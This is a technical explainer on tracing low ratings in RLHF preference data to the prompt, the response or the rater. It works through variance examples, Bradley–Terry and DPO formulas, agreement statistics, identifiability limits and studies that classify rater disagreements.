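# Tracing low ratings in preference data to the prompt, the model or the rater

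## What can a low rating mean?

Chat assistants and other large language models learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements of what they write. A person reads a request, then either marks which response to it is better or rates a single response. Developers train the model on these judgements so that responses like the well-rated ones become more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces it to problems where people find it hard to put into words what they want.

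A response often gets a low rating because it is poor. But the prompt may have left out something the rater wanted, the rater may have made a mistake, or the rater may prefer a different kind of answer. These causes need different remedies, and the rating alone doesn't show which one applies.

### From a judgement to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt, the text that a user or a data team gives to a language model. The model, which has usually been trained on example instructions and answers, writes two responses. A rater compares them and enters a preference label, which is a recorded judgement that one response is better than another, or a score for a single response. Many raters are paid workers, but some teams use a language model, known as an LLM judge. Products also collect labels from ordinary users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what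 we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added such data to the training signals for a ChatGPT update. It says that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but the button does not record what went wrong.

A rater may score one response from 1 to 5, or compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. In MultiPref, four raters compare each of about 10,000 pairs and say whether their preference is slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters score each response separately from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels for both datasets. It turns the HelpSteer2 scores into comparisons by subtracting one response's score from the other's, and counts a gap of one point as a slight preference and two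 or more as a significant one.

Developers discard much of this detail before training. They commonly reduce a graded comparison to a choice between A and B, and when several raters have judged the same pair, they usually take the majority vote. A pair that split four raters three to one then looks the same in the training data as a pair on which all four agreed. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that on complex tasks the majority may outvote the people who know the subject, and that voting can hide minority views.

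The labels then train a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a given prompt. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the log loss, averaged over all pairs:

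loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose A's score is 2 higher than B's. The loss is about 0.13 if the label favours A and about 2.13 if it favours B. A label for B also pushes the scores together roughly seven times as hard as a label for A pushes them apart. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore have the most influence on the next adjustment, whether they are right or wrong.

The same formula shows the effect of majority vote. If three of four raters prefer A and the developer trains on all four labels, the loss for that pair alone is lowest when the probability of A being preferred is 0.75, which corresponds to a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. If the developer trains only on the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling however large the lead grows. The formula has no term for the fourth rater's reasons in either case.

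In the last step, the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, where the scores are more reliable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO replaces the score r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more probable response y to prompt x is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model.

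"Chosen" means only that a response was better than the alternative. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct, since both responses in a pair can be wrong, or both right.

### One prompt and four low ratings

The prompt "Compute the variance of 2, 4, 6" has two correct answers, depending on whether the numbers are the whole population of interest or a sample from something larger. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. The mean here is 4, and the squared distances from it are 4, 0 and 4, which sum to 8. For a whole population, one divides by 3 and gets the population variance, 8/3. For a sample, one divides by 2 and gets the sample variance, 4, which corrects for a tendency to underestimate the spread. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, divides by the number of values by default and returns 8/3, while pandas, a Python library for tables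 of data, divides by one less and returns 4.

| Prompt | Response with a low rating | What lay behind the rating | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Compute the variance of 2, 4, 6" | 8/3 | The rater expected 4 | Underspecified prompt | Add the missing detail, or train the model to ask or to name its convention |
| "Compute the variance of 2, 4, 6" | 8 | The answer is wrong on either convention | Response failure | Keep the label and train on it |
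| "Compute the sample variance of 2, 4, 6" | 4 | The rater overlooked "sample" and expected 8/3 | Rater error | Correct or drop the label; retrain the rater if it recurs |
| "Compute the sample variance of 2, 4, 6" | 4, after a long and correct derivation | The rater wanted the number alone | Taste difference | Keep the label and note whose taste it reflects |

An underspecified prompt is a request that leaves out information needed to decide which response is better. In the first row, nobody has made a statistical mistake. But if the label goes into training unchanged, the reward model may learn to penalize dividing by 3 even when a user wants the population variance. Testing the label against a reference answer, which is an independently checked answer, won't prevent this if whoever prepared the reference considered only one convention. Real prompts can be even less specific. In HelpSteer2,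 a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input.

The answer "8" is a response failure because it is bad under every reasonable reading of the prompt. The model added up the squared distances but did not divide the total. This is the only row in which the low rating serves the purpose developers collect ratings for, so a team that filtered it out as noise would lose a good example.

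A label is a rater error if the rater would withdraw it once they understood the task and the facts. Here, pointing the rater to the word "sample" should be enough. The definition does not depend on how many colleagues voted the other way, because a lone dissenter may be the only one who read the prompt properly.

A taste difference is a disagreement that remains when raters read the prompt the same way and agree on the facts. One rater may learn from a full derivation that another finds a nuisance, and more checking will not resolve their disagreement. A majority vote would impose the more common taste on everyone. Keeping each rater's label, with a record of who gave it, leaves open the option of a model that adapts its answers to the user.

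The boundary between the first row and the last is not sharp, because the user could also have written "just the number, please". One workable way to draw it is to follow Zhang and colleagues, who sort disagreements in the two datasets into four classes. They class a disagreement as underspecification when the two responses address distinct, valid interpretations of the task, and as response style when it concerns length, format or technical depth. By that standard, 8/3 and 4 answer different questions, while the short and the long derivation answer the same one. The other two classes are refusals and errors. The errors class covers faults in a response that some raters miss or weigh less heavily than others do. It therefore falls under two rows of the table, because the response has failed and a rater may have erred as well.

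"Bad label" can mean a low score or a mistaken one. The low score for "8" is correct, while a thumbs-up would be a mistake that no search through the low ratings would find. Similarly, "the model" can mean the language model that answered or the reward model that learns to score answers. A response failure is a fault of the language model, whereas a mistaken label harms the reward model first and affects the language model only through later training. DPO uses a single network as both, which makes them even easier to confuse.

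### When the rating instructions are unclear

Raters work from the user's prompt and a set of rating instructions, and either can be vague. Suppose one response calculates a variance correctly but explains it poorly, while another explains the method clearly but makes a mistake in the last line. If the instructions are only "choose the better response", each rater has to decide whether the correct answer or the clear explanation matters more. Two raters can then disagree even if they interpret the prompt the same way and both notice the mistake. To fix this, the data team has to state the criteria in the instructions and collect the labels again, because rewriting the user's prompt would not help.

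*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes the two problems, drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. It uses "ambiguity" when the instructions contain too little information to determine the label, and "impossibility" when the item itself does. The bare variance prompt is an impossible item by this definition. For ambiguity, the paper recommends better instructions or a better set of categories, and for impossibility, reprocessing or removing the data. It also lists error, subjectivity and identity. Identity covers labels from the wrong kind of rater, such as an AI system in a task meant to capture human preferences. The list rightly omits response failure, because a low score for a bad answer is not a labelling problem.

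Their advice on subjectivity fits preference data less well. They suggest improving the instructions, which makes sense for a team that needs one consistent standard. An instruction to favour short answers would make the labels for the long derivation more uniform, but those labels would then reflect the team's taste instead of the raters'.

Vague criteria seem to be common and partly deliberate. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many protocols for collecting preferences underspecify how raters should judge, especially when the raters are experts, because the organisers do not think they should tell experts what to consider. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends offering raters an "unsure" option and counting how often they use it. Heavy use may mean that the items are ambiguous or that the criteria are unclear. The count does not distinguish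 between the two, but the option does keep forced guesses from being recorded as preferences.

Researchers worried about misplaced blame before RLHF became popular. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) models crowdsourced labelling as a triangle of worker, input and annotation scheme, and computes a quality score for each that depends on the other two scores. The aim was to avoid mistaking poor work for ambiguous data, or the reverse. Misplaced blame also affects raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of raters and declined to pay them. If the items or instructions were at fault, the next group of raters would have disagreed just as much.

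### Agreement and kappa

Teams mostly look for trouble by measuring agreement, the degree to which independent raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters match, but some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

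where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. To find P_e, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each category and adds up the products.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each picks the first response half the time, the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4. If each picks the first response 80 per cent of the time, P_e rises to 0.68 and kappa drops to about 0.06, although they still agree on 70 pairs.

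Agreement between raters is modest in preference data. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which counts small differences between two raters less than large ones, of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters therefore disagree often, but we can't determine from these figures whether the prompts, the instructions, the raters' attention or their tastes are responsible. Harvey and colleagues add that agreement is not necessarily a meaningful measure for preference tasks.

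High agreement can also mislead, because raters may all misread a concept in the same way. If every rater on a project had learned to divide by one less than the number of values, they would all mark down "8/3", and the gap in the prompt would not show up in the agreement figures.

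## Can the cause be read off the labels alone?

Suppose that a very large number of raters compare response A with response B, and that 70 per cent of their labels favour A. Nobody can work out from these labels why the other 30 per cent favour B, because several quite different situations produce the same split:

- A small quality gap. A is slightly better, and chance decides how the two responses strike a rater on the day. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, gives A 70 per cent of the labels.
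- Label flips. A label flip is a comparison recorded the wrong way round, for instance because the rater clicked the wrong button. If the true preference rate for A is 90 per cent and a quarter of the labels come out flipped, A's share is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.
- Two readings of the prompt. Asked to compare answers to "Compute the variance of 2, 4, 6", 70 per cent of raters take the numbers for a sample and prefer 4, while 30 per cent take them for a whole population and prefer 8/3.
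- Two tastes. Everyone reads the prompt the same way, but 70 per cent want the bare number and 30 per cent want the derivation.
- A false belief. The prompt asks for the sample variance, and 30 per cent of raters wrongly believe that this means dividing by the number of values.

The flip account has endless versions of its own. Write q for the true preference rate and ε for the flip rate, the share of labels that come out the wrong way round. Then

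share for A = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε

For every flip rate from 0 to 0.3, some value of q gives 70 per cent. At a flip rate of 0.1, q is 75 per cent, and at 0.3, q is 100 per cent. A flip rate of 0.75 also works if q is 10 per cent, in which case B is the better response and most of the labels are wrong.

A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this pair exactly gives A a lead of 0.85 in all of these cases. The reason, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), is that comparison data encode only the probability that one response beats another on a given prompt, however the labels came about, and Bradley–Terry training fits those probabilities as closely as possible.

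Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the point in a more general form. They describe a comparison by three numbers. The average preference μ runs from −1, when everyone favours B, to 1, when everyone favours A. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance between the average preferences of individual raters, so it leaves out any wavering within one rater. The third number, α, is the share of answers that would be a tie or an abstention if the form allowed it. Anonymous forced choices determine μ, because A's share is (1 + μ)/2, but they allow any α and τ that satisfy

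α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If A gets 70 per cent of the labels, μ = 0.4. Persistent disagreement can then be anything from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60 per cent of answers may be random picks by raters who see a tie. In that extreme case, the other 40 per cent of raters prefer A, so A still gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If two explanations predict the same labels, any test based on the labels alone is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

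This assumes the developer has an exact figure of 70 per cent, which real datasets don't provide. With four raters per pair, as in MultiPref, a pair with a true 70/30 split gets a unanimous vote for A about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴).

### Observations that separate the causes

Other kinds of observation can help identify the cause, but more labels of the same kind won't. The table shows what each account predicts for four such observations. Retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. An "obvious winner" is a response that raters of either taste would find better under either reading of the prompt.

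| What lies behind the 70 per cent | Retest agreement | Share for A once the prompt settles the reading | Share for A once raters see a reference answer | Share for the better response on pairs with an obvious winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quality gap, with fresh chance each time | 0.58 | 70% | 70% | Near 100% |
| True rate of 90%, a quarter of labels flipped at random | 0.58 to 0.625 | 70% | 70% | At most 75% |
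| Two readings | Near 1 | Near 100% or near 0% | 70%, unless it also settles the reading | Near 100% |
| Two stable tastes | Near 1 | 70% | 70% | Near 100% |
| False belief held by 30% | Near 1 | 70% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| No preference in 60%, who pick at random | 0.70 | 70% | 70% | Near 100% |

If every label is a fresh random draw, a rater picks A twice with probability 0.7² and B twice with probability 0.3², so retest agreement is 0.58. If the split comes from stable readings, tastes or beliefs, each rater repeats the earlier label except for occasional lapses, and agreement is near 1. Saravanan and colleagues use this difference to estimate τ. They subtract the rate at which raters disagree with their own earlier labels from the rate at which two different raters disagree, which gives τ/2. Here different raters disagree 42 per cent of the time, so τ is 0 if raters also disagree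 with their own earlier labels 42 per cent of the time, and 0.84 if they never do.

Mixtures of real disagreement and random error are harder to recognise. Suppose 90 per cent of raters firmly prefer A, 10 per cent firmly prefer B, and a quarter of all labels flip at random. Retest agreement is then 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and it would take several hundred repeated labels to distinguish that from 0.58. Raters may also remember their first answer, which raises agreement without making their preference firmer. A rater who has misunderstood which end of the scale is "better" will flip every label and still agree with themselves perfectly.

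Even when raters repeat their labels on a retest, their disagreement with one another could come from different readings of the prompt, different tastes or false beliefs. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that their stable rater type may reflect lasting values, a personal scoring standard or an interpretation of the task. To separate readings from tastes, a team can add the missing detail to the prompt and collect new labels. If the prompt now says "sample variance", raters who preferred 8/3 because they assumed a population should switch to 4, while those who like derivations have no reason to change. The added detail has to settle only which question the user asked, because a line such as "just the number, please" might also end the disagreement over derivations.

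Comparing the labels with a reference answer exposes a false belief, even one that all the raters share and that retests and agreement statistics would miss. Showing the raters that answer with an explanation then reveals whether they would withdraw their labels.

Pairs with an obvious winner help distinguish flipped labels from a small quality gap. If a quarter of labels flip regardless of content, even a perfect response can't get more than 75 per cent of the labels against a terrible one, whereas a small gap in one pair doesn't limit the shares in other pairs. A third response of middling quality can serve the same purpose. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with 70 per cent of the labels. Under Bradley–Terry without flips, A should beat C with about 84 per cent. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the true rates are 90 per cent for the neighbouring pairs and nearly 99 per cent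 for A against C, but A's recorded share against C is only 74 per cent. If the split instead comes from two groups of raters with exactly opposite rankings, A's share against C stays at 70 per cent.

These predictions assume a constant flip rate, but raters probably make more mistakes on close or difficult pairs. If the error rate can vary from pair to pair, the rate on obvious pairs no longer tells us the rate on the others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, notes that without further assumptions, binary choices do not determine how difficult each comparison was. The same problem arises in language-model training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability weight, so any single label can be explained as an error by a low enough weight. The method gets a definite answer only by assuming that most comparisons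 are reliable.

Two simple changes to the rating form also help. A "no preference" button reveals ties that a forced choice hides. Showing each pair in both orders reveals position bias, the tendency to favour whichever response comes first. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that ratings from a single order cannot separate this bias from a real preference in an LLM judge. If A always came first, its 70 per cent share might be due entirely to position bias, in which case swapping the order would reduce it to 30 per cent.

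Asking each rater to pick the best of three responses can reveal opposing preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the raters have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair then splits 50/50, however many raters take part, as it would if all raters were indifferent. But if one half scores three responses at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2, the middle response gets only about 12 per cent of the picks when raters choose among all three, compared with 33 per cent if all raters are indifferent. Their general result recovers the distribution of preferences, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the responses are varied enough. It does not show whether the two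 groups differ in taste or in how they read the prompt.

Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of comparison with identical average preferences. The right action was to remove noise in the first, personalise in the second and ask the user in the third. A rule based on ordinary labels performed near chance, and only repeated labels combined with an abstention option identified all three. They used 512 ordinary labels per comparison. Real datasets have three to five, so a team would have to pool its estimates over many similar comparisons.

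### Estimating reliability and reward together

When repeated labels and reference answers are too expensive, a team can try to learn more from the labels it has by tracking who gave them. A rater who disagrees with colleagues on many pairs may be less reliable. The standard method goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), a paper on estimating error rates in patient records when the true answer is unavailable.

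Each item has an unknown true label, and each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label when a particular one is true. The method starts from a guess, such as the majority vote. It then alternates between computing the probability of each possible true label from the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices, treating those probabilities as fractional counts. Suppose a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time votes for B, two raters who are right 60 per cent of the time vote for A, and A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand. The votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if B is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if A is. B is therefore better with probability 0.8, even though two of the three raters chose A.

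Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to preference labels before training with DPO. Each label is A, B or a tie. They keep the most probable true label for each pair, drop the pairs that come out tied, and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The method requires a latent true preference for every comparison. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean this as a single objectively correct answer, but the calculation still counts every departure from it against the rater.

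Other methods estimate the reward and the raters' reliability in one model. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare two ways to do this. Write σ(x) for the Bradley–Terry probability at a lead of x. An earlier model called Crowd-BT gives the probability that rater s prefers A as

β_s σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − β_s) σ(r_B − r_A)

Here 1 − β_s is the rater's flip rate. Their own method uses σ(β_s(r_A − r_B)), in which a less competent rater responds more weakly to differences in quality. An ideal rater has a β_s of 1, a rater who answers at random has a β_s of 0, and one who systematically picks the worse response has a β_s of −1. The two formulas give different results for easy pairs. When r_A − r_B = 5, a rater with a flip rate of 0.25 picks A about 75 per cent of the time under Crowd-BT, while a rater with β_s = 0.5 picks A about 92 per cent of the time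 under their method.

On real data the gains were small. The larger of their two datasets has 250,249 comparisons in which raters judged which of two faces was older. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.0 per cent of pairs correctly, and the new method 79.2 per cent. The organisers had already removed raters who failed on pairs with a large age gap, which may have left little for the method to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0 to 69.6 per cent, and Crowd-BT reached 70.0. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44 per cent of all raters, plain Bradley–Terry got much worse, while the methods that model rater competence declined far less. Joint estimation therefore seems most useful against raters who answer at random or always click the same side.

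The Dawid–Skene method is less suited to the other causes, because it relies on raters making mistakes independently given the true label. A misreading shared by several raters violates this condition. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the condition for LLM judges, which often share training data, but can then give only a range for the quantities of interest. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes it by allowing for shared errors that depend on measured features of the text, such as length or style. That would help if raters all overrate long answers, but not if they share a false belief that no recorded feature reflects. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 test items on which all nine LLM judges in a panel were wrong. Reweighting the votes can't correct these items, because no judge voted for the right answer.

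Joint estimation also has trouble telling a difference in taste from adversarial rating. Suppose the same 30 per cent of raters disagree with the majority on every pair. The method of Shejole and colleagues can fit their labels with a β_s of −1, its value for an adversarial rater. But the labels fit equally well if everyone is competent and the two groups want opposite things. Chidambaram and colleagues take the second view, sorting raters into types and training a separate language model for each. The likelihood is the same under both descriptions, so the developer has to choose between them. A third description fits equally well, in which the 30 per cent are right and the majority are adversarial. Shejole and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant c and dividing all competences by c leaves the likelihood unchanged. They remove this freedom by fixing the average and the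 spread of the rewards, but c = −1 preserves both. Something else, such as a prior belief that most raters are competent, has to determine the sign of the rewards.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

The same difficulty appears whenever someone tries to infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows a person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and bias. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

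Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. They call the proof trivial: a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy fits any reward function, so the behaviour rules none out. Their example is a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

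A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and describe three degenerate pairs that do well by this measure:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
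- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces π in one short step, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. A preference for simplicity also cannot rule out the reverse of a sensible pair. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), which describes a person who wants the opposite and is perversely bad at getting it, and adding the two minus signs adds almost no length. These claims hold for any reasonable programming language, though one could contrive a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

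Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length, because it must include a lot of detail about human biases. This argument is weaker, because people's wants and biases produce their behaviour, so a program that describes them might be the shortest way to generate the policy, however long it is. Even then, the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer, and no further behaviour would count against it, since both pairs predict the same actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory to make predictions, but the difference between the pairs matters a great deal to a developer who trains a model to maximise R and might get −R.

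### What carries over to ratings

A rating also combines what someone wants with how well they judge. A rater who marks down a long, correct derivation may value correctness but have checked it badly, or may value brevity and have judged well. Similarly, a flip rate of 0.75 with a true preference rate of 10 per cent gives the same expected share of labels as a flip rate of 0.25 with a true preference rate of 90 per cent.

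Other parts of the result apply less well to preference data. Correctness often has a standard independent of the rater's behaviour. For example, 8 is the wrong variance for 2, 4, 6 whatever anyone wants. Raters also answer a question under instructions, which makes it much more plausible that they are trying to pick the better response than the worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that an agent ignorant of the true reward risks at least half of the worst possible loss, but a team with reference answers for part of its data is not in that position.

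Asking raters follow-up questions does not solve the problem alone, because the observer in the theorem already knows the answers. A complete policy includes what the person would say when asked. A rater's "sorry, I misread it" is one more action, and some strange planner would also produce it. It is evidence of a mistake only if we assume that the rater is sincere and now understands the task better.

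Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few "normative assumptions", about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. People routinely judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

In the 70/30 example, assuming that raters do better than chance rules out the flip rate of 0.75, but still allows any rate from 0 to 0.3 and every account that involves no flips. If we also assume that flips are equally common on easy and hard pairs, we can work out the flip rate ε from pairs with an obvious winner. If we assume that raters who withdraw a label after hearing a correct explanation were mistaken, we can tell false beliefs from tastes, although some raters may give way only because the explanation comes from their employer. Most people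 would accept these assumptions, and each one makes a particular observation informative. Modest assumptions are therefore enough to identify flips and false beliefs, provided that the team collects the extra observations.

Modest assumptions are not enough when the cause is taste. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when raters want different things, even their average reward cannot be recovered from anonymous labels. It also proves that DPO instead follows a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives. Better data could show how many raters hold each taste, but developers would still have to decide how much a minority taste should count.

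Whether a label is a mistake depends on why the developers asked people for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgement, providing evidence about some matter, and exercising authority over how the system should behave. It places Anthropic's early RLHF work under evidence, because the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and did not filter them by agreement. A label favouring the derivation is a mistake by the project's standard if raters stand in for developers who want bare numbers, but it is a legitimate vote if raters have authority of their own, even when 70 per cent of their colleagues vote the other way.

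## How much disagreement comes from each source?

Researchers have two main ways to estimate how often each cause occurs. They can read disputed comparisons and sort them by apparent cause, or they can calculate how much of the variation in labels goes with the rater, the item or the rating instructions. Researchers who sorted disputes over chat responses by hand most often attributed them to response length, and they attributed about a fifth to underspecified prompts. In a study of physicians who rated medical answers, consistently harsh or lenient raters accounted for very little of the variation, and most of it was specific to the individual case.

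### Sorting disputes by hand

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 as disputed if its raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. By this rule, 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2 are disputed. Raters on both sides reported a significant preference in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

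The researchers developed ten categories from a random sample of 100 disputed pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed.

| Category | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
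| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Technical depth and the knowledge assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | How to word a refusal | 20% | 0% |
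| Errors | Faults that some raters missed or weighed less heavily | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161 and 162 per cent because one pair can belong to several categories. The average disputed pair has about 1.6 recorded causes. For example, if one response is a short paragraph and the other a long list with headings, raters may be disagreeing about verbosity, format or both. Because of this overlap, adding the four style categories together does not give the share of disputes about style. In HelpSteer2, that share could be anything from 44 per cent, if every style dispute also involved verbosity, to 100 per cent.

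Some of the differences between the datasets come from their prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built for research on harmful requests, which probably explains why a fifth of its disputes involve two refusals and none of HelpSteer2's do. Other differences may be due to chance. A share of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 11 with 50. The gap between 14 and 24 per cent for errors is therefore not firm evidence that raters miss more faults in HelpSteer2.

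All of these figures are shares of disputed pairs. As a share of all pairs, disputes from underspecification make up about 8 per cent in MultiPref (0.20 × 0.39) and 5 per cent in HelpSteer2, and disputes from errors make up 5 to 6 per cent in both. Neither set of figures measures how many prompts are underspecified or how many responses are bad, because raters don't disagree when they all read a vague prompt the same way or all reject a bad response.

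The sorters agreed with each other only moderately. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of categories as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the sorters had to infer the raters' reasons from the prompt and the two responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so verbosity is a plausible explanation for almost any dispute, even one caused by a rater clicking the wrong option.

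Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections" rather than rater errors. Their table supports the importance of style, but it can't show that rater errors are rare, because none of its ten categories, not even "errors", covers careless or confused raters. The selection rule may also have removed many careless labels, since raters who see little difference between two responses are likely to report a slight preference or a tie. An earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues (2023), described in Xu and Jurgens's survey, included "sloppy annotations" alongside ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the main source of disagreement in that study, which looked at offensive language.

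### How variance is divided

Generalizability theory comes from research on testing, where examiners want to know how much a candidate's mark depends on who happened to grade the paper. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a tutorial on applying it to ratings by language models. The researcher first names the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as responses. The researcher then lists the facets, which are the conditions that could just as well have been different, such as the rater or the wording of the instructions. In the simplest design, every rater scores every response once, and each score is a sum of four parts:

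score = overall mean + response effect + rater effect + remainder

Suppose one rater gives three responses 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. The second rater is harsher by one point, and the rater effect accounts for the whole difference between them. If the second rater instead gives 3, 4 and 5, both have the same average, so there is no rater effect. But they rank the responses in opposite orders, and this disagreement goes into the remainder as an interaction between rater and response. The remainder also contains momentary noise, which is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same response again. A team needs such repeated scores to separate the interaction from the noise.

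Kishore illustrates the method with simulated data, in which three human raters score 120 written requests by learners of English from 0 to 5. The estimated variances are 0.871 for responses, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the remainder, or 62, 10 and 28 per cent of the total. Estimating these components is the first stage, called a G-study. The second stage, a D-study, uses them to predict how reliable the average of n raters would be:

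reliability = V_response / (V_response + V_remainder / n)

Reliability is 0.69 with one rater and 0.87 with three. The formula omits the rater effect because a harsh rater who scores every response lowers all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. If the absolute level of the score matters, the researcher adds V_rater / n to the denominator, and the two figures fall to 0.62 and 0.83.

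Harshness therefore affects a single low rating much more than a comparison. If one rater scores two responses 5 and 3 and a harsher rater scores them 4 and 2, the gap is two points in both cases, so the harshness disappears when HelpSteer2's scores are converted to comparisons. Harshness still affects thumbs-down ratings and filters that remove every response with an average score below 3.

A variance split also counts an error as signal if all the raters share it. Kishore built a preference for long answers into simulated language-model scores. Averaged over three models and four versions of the instructions, the scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual tests of agreement. The bias showed up only in a direct check against length, where the models' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human scores for each standard deviation of length.

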